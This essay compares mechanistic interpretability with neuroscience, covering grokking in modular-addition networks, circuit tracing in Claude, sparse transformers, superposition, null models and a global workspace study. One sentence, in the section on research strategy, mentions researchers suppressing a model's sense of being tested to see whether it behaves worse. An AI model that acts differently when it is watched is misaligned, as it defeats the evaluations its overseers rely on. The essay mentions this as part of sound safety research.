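Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) to add two numbers, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. The network had over 200,000 weights and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it got nearly all of the rest right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

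The network turned out to treat each number as a position on a circle. The account has four steps:

1. The network represents the number a by two waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a circle. Here w is 2πk ÷ 113, and k is the number of times the point goes round as a runs through all 113 numbers. It does the same for b.
2. It combines the waves to find the position of the sum:

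   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores from circles with different values of k and chooses the answer with the highest total.

On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is one o'clock.

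With only one circle, the wrong answers next to the right one score nearly as well, at 0.87 compared with 1. The extra circles solve this. The table adds two more to the clock, on which each hour is 90° and 150°:

| Hours between the candidate and the right answer | 30° circle | 90° circle | 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
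| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel everywhere else. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The researchers checked this account in several ways. For 433 of the 512 units in the main processing layer, a formula using waves of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. When they replaced those units' activity with the formulas, the network's accuracy didn't change and its error, already tiny, rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the output was left over from memorising.

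The explanation also allowed Nanda and colleagues to track the five frequencies during training and find progress that did not show up in the test scores. The network had built up the circular method gradually, well before its answers to new pairs suddenly improved. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

Few explanations in neuroscience have been checked this thoroughly. But the account didn't explain how the network carries out step 2, which requires multiplication, an operation a single unit can't do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had shown what this layer outputs but not how its units produce that output. The paper's explanation, for a closely related network, is that the units together approximate the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles, with each unit supplying one rectangle.

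### Clocks, pizzas and a dispute that access didn't settle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that other networks solve the same problem differently. They called the method described earlier the Clock. Their alternative, the Pizza, uses the inside of the circle.

On a clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 11 and 2, and 12 and 1. The points halfway between the numbers in each pair all lie on one line through the centre. For pairs that add up to 2, the halfway points lie on a different line. A network can therefore find the sum by averaging the two positions and checking which line the result falls on, or which thin slice of the pizza it falls in. This needs something like an absolute value, which simple units compute much more easily than a product.

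The method has a characteristic weakness. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The Pizza's score is therefore the Clock's multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

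Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention (the operation that moves information between positions in the input) and one whose attention was fixed. When they restricted the second network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. It got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because two numbers on opposite sides of one circle can be close together on another. The network with ordinary attention behaved more like a Clock. Like the two one-bit adders, the two networks do the same task in different ways, but nobody chose how their methods would differ.

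McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) disagree about how different the networks are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both follow one general method, related to an old theorem about remainders. For example, many numbers leave 3 when divided by 7, and many leave 10 when divided by 13, but the only number below 91 that does both is 10. On this account, the units for each frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the one that all the sets share. They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number at which the addition starts again from zero.

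Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined groups of units with the same frequency in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed Clock, the units' inputs formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza, and the units were most active when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to identify the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues had relied mostly on the networks' outputs, so the two sets of measurements could both be correct. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still used Zhong and colleagues' measure on networks trained with several learning rules, and every one scored well inside the Clock's range.

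This dispute is partly about what the networks do and partly about how much two methods may differ before they count as different algorithms. No recording can settle the second question. Even so, it is striking that specialists with complete access have spent more than three years on networks of this size. They have also made progress on why the circles appear. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each unit's final frequency to its initial random weights.

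Networks that multiply instead of adding show why researchers should be cautious about concluding that a network has no neat explanation. When researchers analysed them with the same waves, every frequency seemed to matter, which suggested a messier method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from the analysis. For example, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 as 3² and 6 as 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the same remainder that 12 leaves. When the researchers reanalysed the same networks with the numbers arranged by exponent, a few frequencies stood out and the networks' method looked like addition on a circle again.

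### Tracing a sum through Claude

Modular addition has an exact mathematical description, unlike most of what a language model does. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Unboxing the Black Box*, that most research so far addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe one such fragment. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the research laboratory Transluce identified the units in a small Llama model that were most active when it made this mistake. Some had previously responded to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but said the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line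 program.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a more systematic attempt, *Circuit Tracing*. In a language model, attention alternates with layers of units that process what attention brings together. The researchers kept the attention and replaced the layers of units with a much larger set of features. They trained the features, only a few of which are active at once, to produce nearly the same results as the units, and labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it. They could then draw a graph for a given prompt, showing which features contributed to which others and to the answer.

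Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One prompt asked for 36 + 59, and the graph had roughly these steps:

1. Some features represented the approximate size of each number, and others represented its last digit.
2. One path combined the approximate sizes into a rough total, somewhere around 92.
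3. Another path contained a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. It led to features for answers that end in 5.
4. The two paths together favoured 95.

The rough path only has to narrow the total to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because exactly one of them ends in 5. The model therefore gets the right answer without carrying a 1, though its explanations of how it adds describe a different method. Combining the two paths resembles the method that McCracken and colleagues propose for modular addition, because each path leaves several candidates and only one fits both. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, for instance when the model worked out the year of a journal article from the volume number and the year the journal began.

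A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested some of their graphs by intervening in the original. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and the model answered Austin. When they swapped those for features for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step instead of having memorised the whole answer.

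The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from these successes. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, adds that the graphs don't explain why attention goes to one word and not another, and that they are hard to read when a feature prevents an answer. In the smaller model on which Anthropic developed the method, the replacement on its own predicted the same next fragment of text as the original only about half the time. The researchers therefore added corrections for each prompt to make the two match exactly, and these corrections represent unexplained computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that a few dozen words could take a person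 several hours to analyze.

Anthropic has since filled in some of this. In July 2025 its researchers extended the graphs to attention, and in October 2025 they published a detailed account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve, and attention compares this with the position that represents the line's width. In 2026 Anthropic published work identifying patterns of activity for emotions such as calm and anger. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's blog post, explains that engineers can turn these patterns up or down to change how the model behaves. Like representation engineering, this lets them control the behavior without yet explaining it.

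### Networks designed to be readable

If training produces weights that nobody can read, engineers could change how they train the network. An essay from the field's earlier years, *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, argued that people could probably build systems that perform well and are much easier to interpret.

OpenAI researchers tested a version of this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit could then affect only a few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed everything the model could do without and examined what was left.

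In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the circuit that remained, one unit detected quotation marks of either kind and another distinguished single from double. Attention then used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the text, where the model produced the matching mark. A programmer might well have written this procedure. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

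Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so no company is likely to train its main product this way. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and commercial models have many billions. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and linking the two so that the sparse one helps to explain the other, but their results were preliminary.

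A brain might be easier to explain than an ordinary language model in one respect, because its connections are sparse. Each unit in an ordinary network typically connects to every unit in the next layer.

In February 2026 Guide Labs, a start-up, released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights whose predictions pass largely through a layer of concepts, many of which people had named in advance. The company says it performs about as well as models trained on several times as much text, so the design may reduce ability only modestly. But users mainly learn which concepts contributed to each predicted word. The layers that determine which concepts apply are still trained in the usual way, and the design doesn't show how they do so.

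### How much should researchers try to explain?

The researchers with the best access to these networks now disagree about how to use it. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks where it could check the results. In one of its examples, Anthropic researchers had suppressed a model's representation of being tested to see whether the model would then behave worse. They had to locate that representation, but not to know how the model computed it.

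Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, replied the same month in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing and that the field has found better ways to tell whether it is making progress, including the circuits in his own models. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, an older response to a funder's request for proposals, also supports ambition, arguing that if people can learn to explain a network by hand, computers could probably eventually carry out the same steps efficiently enough for the largest models. Amodei took a position between these in 2025, when he set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in models through interpretability by 2027.

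The pragmatists have the better case when research has to be useful soon, because researchers have already used partial methods to find and fix particular faults. But a list of solved tasks doesn't explain how a network works, just as Jonas and Kording's lists of transistors didn't explain how the chip worked. Anyone who needs that explanation, perhaps to rule out a fault no one has thought to look for, still needs the ambitious programme to succeed.

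Olah wants neuroscientists to join interpretability research. In 2026 he gave the opening keynote, by video link, at Cosyne, a large annual conference on computational neuroscience. He asked the organisers not to post it online, so the fullest public description may be in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, whose author attended the talk. By this account, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers can't understand these models, they probably can't understand the brain either. The audience applauded an openly hostile question. The author agreed with Olah about the science but thought he had misjudged his audience, because many of the researchers who mainly wanted to study intelligence had already left for AI companies, and those who remained tended to care about animals.

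Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly the opposite comparison. They claim that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs, despite having much worse access. They attribute this partly to neuroscience being older and better funded, but also take it as a sign that interpretability is hard. No common scale exists for comparing the two kinds of knowledge. They also estimate that interpretability researchers have learned less than a thousandth as much about AIs as engineers know about Deep Blue, but admit that they didn't calculate this figure.

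Olah is right about access, but the argument holds only if language models are no harder to explain than brains in other respects. A large model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that training doesn't favor keeping its parts separate. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that brains might be easier to explain in that way. Failing to explain language models would therefore be discouraging for neuroscience, but it wouldn't show that the fly's brain, or even the human visual system, can't be explained.

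A fairer test of how much access helps would compare a brain and a network that do the same job. The fly's compass roughly matches the network that adds on a circle, because it also does modular addition, with headings starting again from zero after a full circle. Explaining the compass took from 1995, when theorists proposed the basic mechanism, to 2021, when researchers mapped the wiring. Nanda and colleagues published their account of the network in January 2023, a year after other researchers first reported grokking, and Nanda did most of the reverse-engineering himself.

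## Which difficulties of neuroscience carry over to artificial networks, and which do not?

Researchers who have every weight of a network still face problems that neuroscientists would recognise. Some of these problems are the same in both fields, but others only look alike.

### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit is an artificial unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, trained small networks that did this. The simplest interesting case has three features and two units.

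Suppose the features are cats, cars and clouds, and each sets the two units to a different pair of values:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

cloud = (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these are three arrows at 120° to one another. If a picture contains more than one of these things, the network adds their values. A later unit can check for a car by multiplying the first value by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. The checks for cats and clouds use their own pairs of numbers.

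| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat check | Car check | Cloud check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cloud | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The checks work perfectly when the picture contains only one of the three things. With two, each registers at half strength, and with three they cancel out. So superposition works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each thing appears independently in 5% of pictures, about 5% of the pictures with at least one of them have more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, that share rises to 57%. This interference is weaker in larger layers, because thousands of units allow a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

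Unit 1 responds to all three features, so no single label fits it, but each of the three directions has a label that fits. These directions are hard to find. Researchers try to find them with methods such as sparse autoencoders, but Hu and colleagues point out that the resulting features are not the only way to divide up a network's activity.

Mixed selectivity resembles superposition in that one neuron responds to several things, but the neuron that fired only for green diamonds, in the example based on Rigotti and colleagues' work, did more than add colour and shape together. Superposition only adds features, and its purpose is to save units. It also suits features that seldom occur together, whereas mixed selectivity combines variables that matter at the same moment in one task. Separating overlapping features could therefore make a polysemantic unit much easier to understand, but splitting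 the green-diamond neuron into colour and shape would discard the combination that made it useful.

### Selective, decodable or important

Another problem carries over almost unchanged: a unit that responds strongly to one thing may not matter much. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on networks that classify pictures. They scored each unit by comparing its average activation for its favourite class with its average for all the others:

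selectivity = (favourite − others) ÷ (favourite + others)

A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.8. The researchers then ablated units and found that a unit's selectivity score poorly predicted how far the network's accuracy fell.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou et al., 2018) confirmed this, but also found that a unit's selectivity helps predict how much removing it will reduce accuracy on particular classes. Both findings can hold because a large loss on one class may barely change overall accuracy. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing a unit cuts accuracy on one class from 80% to 30% without affecting the others. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.05 percentage points. A claim that a unit is unimportant should therefore specify which classes or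 measure of accuracy it refers to.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead. They could often reduce it substantially without making the network less accurate, and in some cases accuracy improved. In more recent work, one of Hu's co-authors also found that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. Single units can still matter, however. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments by Bau and colleagues in which changing units with a recognisable meaning changed what the network did.

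Like decoders in neuroscience, probes can find information that the network doesn't use. Hu and colleagues describe language models that encoded grammatical properties their training task didn't require. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed such properties from a model's activity and checked whether its predictions changed. A probe's accuracy in recovering a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it. This experiment is much easier to do in a network than in a brain, so people who study networks have less justification for relying on probes alone.

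### When a network makes up for a missing part

Ablation can also mislead in both fields, though for partly different reasons. When one part of a network is ablated, other parts can compensate. Researchers have called this self-repair, or the hydra effect.

Suppose, for example, that one part of a language model adds 3 to the score of the right answer and other parts add 5. A later part then subtracts 2 because the score is so high, which leaves 6. When researchers ablate the first part, the score is lower, so the later part subtracts only 0.5. The final score is 4.5, a drop of 1.5, which is half of what the first part was contributing.

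The zebra finches that sang again two days after losing a brain region probably recovered because their remaining neurons changed. In the network, the remaining weights stay the same after the ablation, and the compensation happens while the model is processing the same text. Researchers can measure this compensation by holding the later part at −2, which lowers the score to 3 and reveals the ablated part's full contribution. Nobody can hold the rest of a bird's brain at the activity it would have had without the damage. But the network's compensation varies from one input to another, according to work that Hu and colleagues cite, so one measurement isn't enough.

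### Dead salmon in a language model

The dead salmon whose brain seemed to respond to photographs has a close counterpart in artificial networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses "dead salmon" for an analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

They showed this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Then they tested whether the main patterns of activity in each layer were correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several were, by the usual standard of a 5% chance of a false alarm. They also trained a simple probe on each layer, which distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance.

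These two results need different remedies. The correlations came from running many tests without correcting for the number of tests, as with the fish, and a standard correction should remove them. The probe's success was real, because a random network still passes on a scrambled version of the words it receives, and reviewers who hate a film use different words from those who love it. It would be wrong to conclude from that success that the network had computed the reviewer's sentiment.

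The remedy for that mistake is a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues compared a trained network with 100 copies that had random weights, and calculated:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all random networks)

If none of the 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1 in 101, or about 1%. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 5%. The researchers applied the test to three probes that interpretability researchers might take as evidence of learning:

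| What the probe recovered | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer did much better | No layer was reliably better |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers were reliably better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia, a small language model) | Much better, even before the first layer | The final layers were reliably better |

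For the third probe, they randomised everything except the model's initial representation of each word. That representation alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' positions. After the random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers added something, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have greatly overestimated how much.

A layer that does no better than random networks may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words, and Méloux and colleagues stress that the test measures only what the trained layers add to it. They slightly overstate the test's power when they say that a comparison with fully random weights rules out every spurious finding (or "dead salmon"). By their own formula, up to 5% of random networks would still pass at the 5% level, and more would if researchers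 tested a dozen layers and reported the best one.

### Too many explanations that fit

Neither remedy helps with non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. Their smallest example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1.

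Researchers who ablate B find that A alone still gives the right output every time. Those who ablate A find the same for B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, because the two are the same size. A different kind of intervention does. When X is 0, the researchers can force one unit to 1 and see whether each proposed circuit predicts what the whole network does:

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary inputs | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
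|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Right | Right | Wrong |
| B alone | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |

Only the circuit with both units remains. Li and colleagues used the same approach on the two sides of the mouse's brain. The approach was easy to apply to the artificial network here because its designer knew which interventions to try. In a large network, the parallel routes may operate only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

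*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper by Méloux and colleagues, measured the problem in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. It contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When the researchers labelled the units in each circuit as logic gates, an average of about 536 sets of labels fitted the circuit's activity, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

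They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two methods of computing XOR with logic gates and looking for places in the network that behaved like the gates, even when activity was swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. So the strictest test in common use couldn't determine which method the network was using.

The problem was far worse in slightly larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

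These numbers are alarming, but a network with two binary inputs is a hard case for identifying a mechanism, because its behaviour can be observed on only four basic input combinations. When the researchers trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model does vastly more, so its behaviour should rule out many more explanations of any one part. But it also has far more parts, which may allow more explanations. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to large models, and they reasonably ask anyone who thinks they don't apply to show why.

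Non-identifiability can leave researchers unable to choose between explanations of a single network, even when they can see all of it. This is a different problem from degeneracy, which concerns differences between animals.

### What complete access changes

As Olah argued, complete access largely solves four of neuroscience's problems, but each leaves something behind:

| Problem in neuroscience | What remains of it in a network |
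|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | Results can depend on which texts researchers choose |
| Too few neurons recorded | Nobody can try every possible input |
| Subjects that change and die | Training again from a different start gives a different network |
| Unknown connection strengths | The file of weights doesn't say what they are for |

Access also makes null models easy to build. A researcher can randomise one layer, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy, and each comparison tests something slightly different. Neuroscientists have no mouse with random synapses to use as a control. The nearest equivalent so far may be a simulation, such as Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain with its connection strengths shuffled. So although both fields are prone to false discoveries, network researchers have much better ways of catching them.

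### Could neurons be easier to read than units?

The comparison doesn't always favour artificial networks. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that single neurons in brains are more informative than people often assume, because firing takes energy and firing rates can't be negative.

Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. They could take one variable each. They could also mix them, with neuron 1 firing at (x + y) ÷ √2 and neuron 2 at (x − y + 1) ÷ √2. The extra 1 keeps neuron 2 from going below zero. Both schemes keep the four situations equally far apart, so they are equally easy to tell apart. If the energy cost of a firing rate is its square, the totals are:

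| x, y | Separate rates | Cost | Mixed rates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.71, 1.41 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.71, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41, 0.71 | 2.5 |

The average energy use is 1 for separate neurons and 1.5 for mixed ones. If firing rates could be negative, both schemes could be centred on zero, and each would use 0.5. Neurons with one clear meaning therefore have an advantage only when firing rates cannot be negative and energy use must be kept low.

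Whittington and Dorrell think this is why researchers find recognisable types of neuron, such as grid cells. It also means that a neuron's responses can reveal which method a brain is using. They describe networks, first studied by Jarvis and colleagues, that learned XOR while receiving an extra input that also indicated the answer. When the extra input was strong, the network relied on it and used two hidden units, but when it was weak, the network used four, one for each combination of the original inputs. Researchers could therefore tell from single units which method a network had learned.

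The example has as many neurons as variables, and the variables are independent. With more variables than neurons, some mixing would be unavoidable. Whittington and Dorrell also say that neurons separate in this way only when the variables occur in enough different combinations. They acknowledge that their thesis is far from proven, especially for vision, where nobody knows the method and often not even the task. The two constraints also occur in artificial networks. Many artificial units can't go below zero, and engineers often penalise large weights during training. The contrast with brains is greatest for the values that a language model passes from layer to layer, which can be negative.

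Regions may also make brains easier to explain than artificial networks. Long fibres take up space and energy, so placing neurons that work together near each other saves both. A unit's position in an ordinary network layer has no meaning, because an engineer could shuffle the units, along with their weights, without changing the network's behaviour. Whittington and Dorrell report that when researchers penalise long connections in artificial networks, the units form maps like those in the visual cortex.

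A map gives researchers a place to start, but the anti-localizationists' objections still apply. Neurons with similar responses sit close together because this saves wiring, but a group of neighbours may still have several functions or depend on other groups. So regional specialisation probably makes some parts of the brain, notably the early visual areas, easier to study, though it may not help much with planning or memory.

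### A global workspace in Claude?

Researchers can also borrow a concept from neuroscience and look for it in a network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) does this with global workspace theory, one of the best-known theories of consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and others developed it for the brain. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them, including those that produce speech.

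In the full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for something similar, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the idea that people can report what they are conscious of. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the chance of the model producing that word, then or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gave each word a direction in each layer. They call the part of the activity made up of a few of these directions the J-space.

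They then tested three structural signatures of a workspace:

- It occupies the middle layers. Meaningful words appeared in the J-space from about a third of the way through the model, and gave way near the end to the word that the model was about to produce.
- Its capacity is limited. About 25 word directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point.
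- It broadcasts. Later layers amplified the J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and certain attention heads (the parts that move information between words) seemed specialised for passing them on.

The first signature depends heavily on the method. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the early layers may contain reportable information in a form that the method can't read. They therefore ran a check without it, giving the model a blend of two countries' names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]." In the early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the start of the supposed workspace, it switched sharply to one country or the other. This resembles "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing spread of activity that, according to the theory, occurs when something becomes conscious. But other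 researchers had already found sharp boundaries of this kind in the middle layers of language models, so the switch may have nothing to do with a workspace.

In global workspace theory, separate specialised processors compete to enter the workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't find these in a language model. The brain's workspace is also thought to sustain itself through loops, whereas activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each word.

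Anthropic asked Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but say that ignition still needs a full demonstration. They also consider twenty-five items too many, since people can hold only three or four in mind, though they accept that several words may describe one idea. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons with long fibres, while the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. They suggest checking whether prefrontal neurons use overlapping directions too, which would be superposition in a brain. Their comments are useful, but they are not detached referees, because the theory is theirs and Anthropic added analyses to the study partly in response to their questions.

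The study can't show that Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. Dehaene and Naccache hold that consciousness is nothing more than being in the workspace, so on their view the evidence matters a great deal, although even they advise caution about comparing Claude with a human mind. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires loops or living tissue could accept every measurement without concluding anything about whether Claude is conscious.

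A workspace in Claude suggests, at most, that training can produce some of a workspace's properties without the brain's loops. It doesn't confirm that the brain has a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that learning systems converge on this arrangement under the right pressures. This is less convincing because the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people describing their own thoughts.

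### Five questions about a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose a sequence of questions for moving from a finding inside a network to a claim about its mechanism. One of the workspace experiments illustrates these questions. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

1. Is the information represented? It was. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often whatever the model had to do with the passage.
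2. Does the model use it? That depended on the task. After the swap, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But it went on writing in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.
3. What is its causal role? The researchers' idea was that the J-space supplies a concept to whatever operation needs it. They tested this by swapping one country, animal, month or number for another in a range of questions. If "China" replaces "France", for instance, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The idea therefore works for some concepts, countries especially, and fails often enough to be incomplete.
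4. How do the parts work together? The attention heads that pass on J-space directions are a start, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't found what puts a concept into the J-space in the first place.
5. What stays the same when the details change? They don't know whether smaller models have a workspace, or when it appears during training.

Researchers can take the questions in any order, and may need to return to an earlier one after answering a later one. Hu and colleagues add that the choice of what to study, whether a unit, a direction or a circuit, is itself a hypothesis. The fifth question partly tests that choice. In some language models, for example, the components that carry out a task change during training while the overall method stays much the same. An explanation that described the method would therefore still be right after one that named the components had gone out of date.

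## Does an AI model that predicts brain activity explain the brain?

Some artificial networks predict the activity of neurons better than any model that neuroscientists have written by hand. This is surprising because engineers trained these networks to label photographs or continue texts, without using any brain recordings. The networks and the brain may perform similar computations. Or both may respond to the same simple properties of the pictures or sentences, which researchers have found explains most of a network's predictive success in some cases.

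### How researchers score a network against a brain

Researchers give the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. They then take one layer of the network and look for a weighted sum of its activations that predicts the response of a single neuron, electrode or voxel:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the layer's activations, and a regression chooses the w's and b. GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model common in this research, has 1,600 activations per layer, while one experiment in a popular dataset has only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, the regression could fit all 384 responses perfectly and still fail to predict the response to a new sentence. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the predictions only on stimuli left out of the fitting.

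Even a perfect model can't predict the noise in brain recordings. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get, and researchers can estimate it by presenting the same stimuli twice. If the two sets of responses have a correlation of 0.25, a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of √0.25, or 0.5, with either set. A network that reaches 0.4 is at 80% of the ceiling. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the network explains 16% of the variance out of a possible 25%, or 64% of the explainable variance. The figures of 80%, 16% and 64% all describe the same result, but they give very different impressions of how well the network predicts brain activity.

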